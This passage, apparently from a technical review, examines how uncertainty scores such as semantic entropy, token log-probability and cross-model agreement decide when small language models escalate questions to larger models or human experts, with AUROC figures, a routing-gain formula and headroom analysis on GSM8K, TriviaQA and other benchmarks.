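Escalation helps only if the small model is wrong and the large one is right. If both are wrong, escalation uses more compute without correcting the answer. Both were wrong on 42.8% of GSM8K problems. A score's AUROC therefore depends on whether it is meant to predict all of the small model's errors or only those the large model corrects.

| Outcome to predict, GSM8K | Semantic entropy | Difficulty |
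|---|---|---|
| Small model wrong | 0.871 | 0.649 |
| Small model wrong and large model right | 0.734 | 0.522 |
| Large model wrong | 0.639 | 0.633 |

The middle row is closest to what a router needs. Escalation tends to fix problems of medium difficulty, because both models solve the easy ones and fail the hardest. Ranking by difficulty puts the hardest problems first, so it does little better than chance here.

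Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives how these AUROCs determine the benefit of routing. Let $a_S$ and $a_L$ be the small and large models' accuracies, and $A_S$ and $A_L$ the score's AUROCs for their errors. For two models, the gain in accuracy over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, is

$$G = a_S(1-a_S)(A_S-0.5) - a_L(1-a_L)(A_L-0.5)$$

The GSM8K figures give a gain of 0.087 − 0.035, or 5.2 percentage points. The Cisco team's measured gains at different rates also average about five points. If the same entropy score had predicted both models' errors equally well, with an AUROC of 0.871, the gain would have been −0.6 points. A score can therefore detect errors very well and still be no better than chance for routing.

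The formula also narrows the gap between entropy and token log-probability. Token log-probability's AUROCs of 0.647 and 0.490 give an average gain of 3.7 points, about 70% of entropy's. However, the study measured it on an answer chosen using all ten samples, and it might do worse if only one answer were generated.

Bouchard confirmed the effect with simulated scores, keeping their AUROC for the current model's errors at 0.9 while making them depend more on difficulty shared between models. The average gain over random escalation fell from 5.7 to 2.0 points on TriviaQA and from 3.9 to −1.1 points on a mathematics dataset.

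A headroom check shows whether any score could make routing more accurate than the large model alone. A perfect router is right whenever either model is right, so its lead over the large model equals the share of questions that only the small model answers correctly. That share was 8.8% on GSM8K but 2.1% on the synthetic arithmetic. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, a preliminary sample contained no such questions, and both models were wrong on 72% of the sample. Researchers can run this check on a small sample before they compute any entropy.

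Routing can still produce savings when headroom is low. Suppose the small model is right on 60% of questions and the large model is right on all of those too. No router can then be more accurate than the large model, but a perfect one could match it by escalating at most 40% of questions. With a single-pass score and $g = 12$, that takes at most 5.8 units instead of 12.

### Agreement among several small models

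A system can ask several different small models instead of sampling one repeatedly. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, gave each question to three small models and scored each answer by its average similarity to the other two. For example, if the similarity is 0.9 between answers A and B, 0.5 between A and C, and 0.4 between B and C, then A scores highest, at 0.70. The system returns the highest-scoring answer if its score is above a threshold, and otherwise calls Llama 3.1 70B.

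The table shows quality when the cascades could use 40% of the large model's computation. Each task has its own quality measure. The comparison cascade uses one small model and its token probabilities.

| Task | Three small models | Token probabilities | 70B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| News summaries | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French–English translation | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
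| TriviaQA | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

The agreement method matched or beat the 70B model on two tasks and came close on summaries, but its lead over token probabilities was tiny on summaries and translation. These results also come from combinations of models that were selected because they performed best on each task.

On TriviaQA, disagreement among the three small models did worse than token probabilities. Soiffer and colleagues attribute this to short answers and to weak small models that disagree too often for the signal to be informative. The extra computation is probably a bigger reason. When the comparison counted only the share of questions escalated, the two methods were almost tied, with average quality of 0.772 and 0.774. But by parameter count, the three small models used about 27% of the large model's computation on every question, which left 13% for escalation, while the single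 model used 11% and left 29%.

Comparing answers from different models can reveal an error that one model repeats in every sample, but only if the others don't share it, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong option, especially if they were accurate or closely related. Two related Llama models did so on 97% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, though giving weak models an equal vote may also have lowered the result.

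Soiffer and colleagues expect the method to fail on code, where one program may run while a similar one does not. The method's time savings, such as 60% on SQuAD, depend on running the small models in parallel.

### Cheaper scores and other uses

Cascades can work well without repeated sampling. Bouchard tested nine scores that need only the answer already produced, on eight models and five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Bouchard left out sampling-based scores because of their cost. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight scores for routing questions from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to larger ones. Two hidden-state probes and perplexity consistently ranked in the top three, ahead of a word-overlap score from five samples. Neither study tested semantic entropy,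 so they show that scores from a single answer are a strong alternative, but not how much accuracy is lost by using them instead.

The break-even rule is much easier to meet when questions go to a person. If a small-model answer costs a tenth of a cent and an expert's review costs $5, then $g$ is 5,000, and ten samples save money unless the system escalates more than 99.8% of questions. AUROC is also a better guide here. If the expert is right 98% of the time, the second term of Bouchard's formula is at most 0.01, so the benefit depends almost entirely on how well the score predicts the model's errors.

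If the system withholds uncertain answers instead of escalating them, sampling no longer has to be cheaper than calling the larger model. The difficulty control is still needed, because a rule based only on the question could withhold the same answers without repeated sampling.
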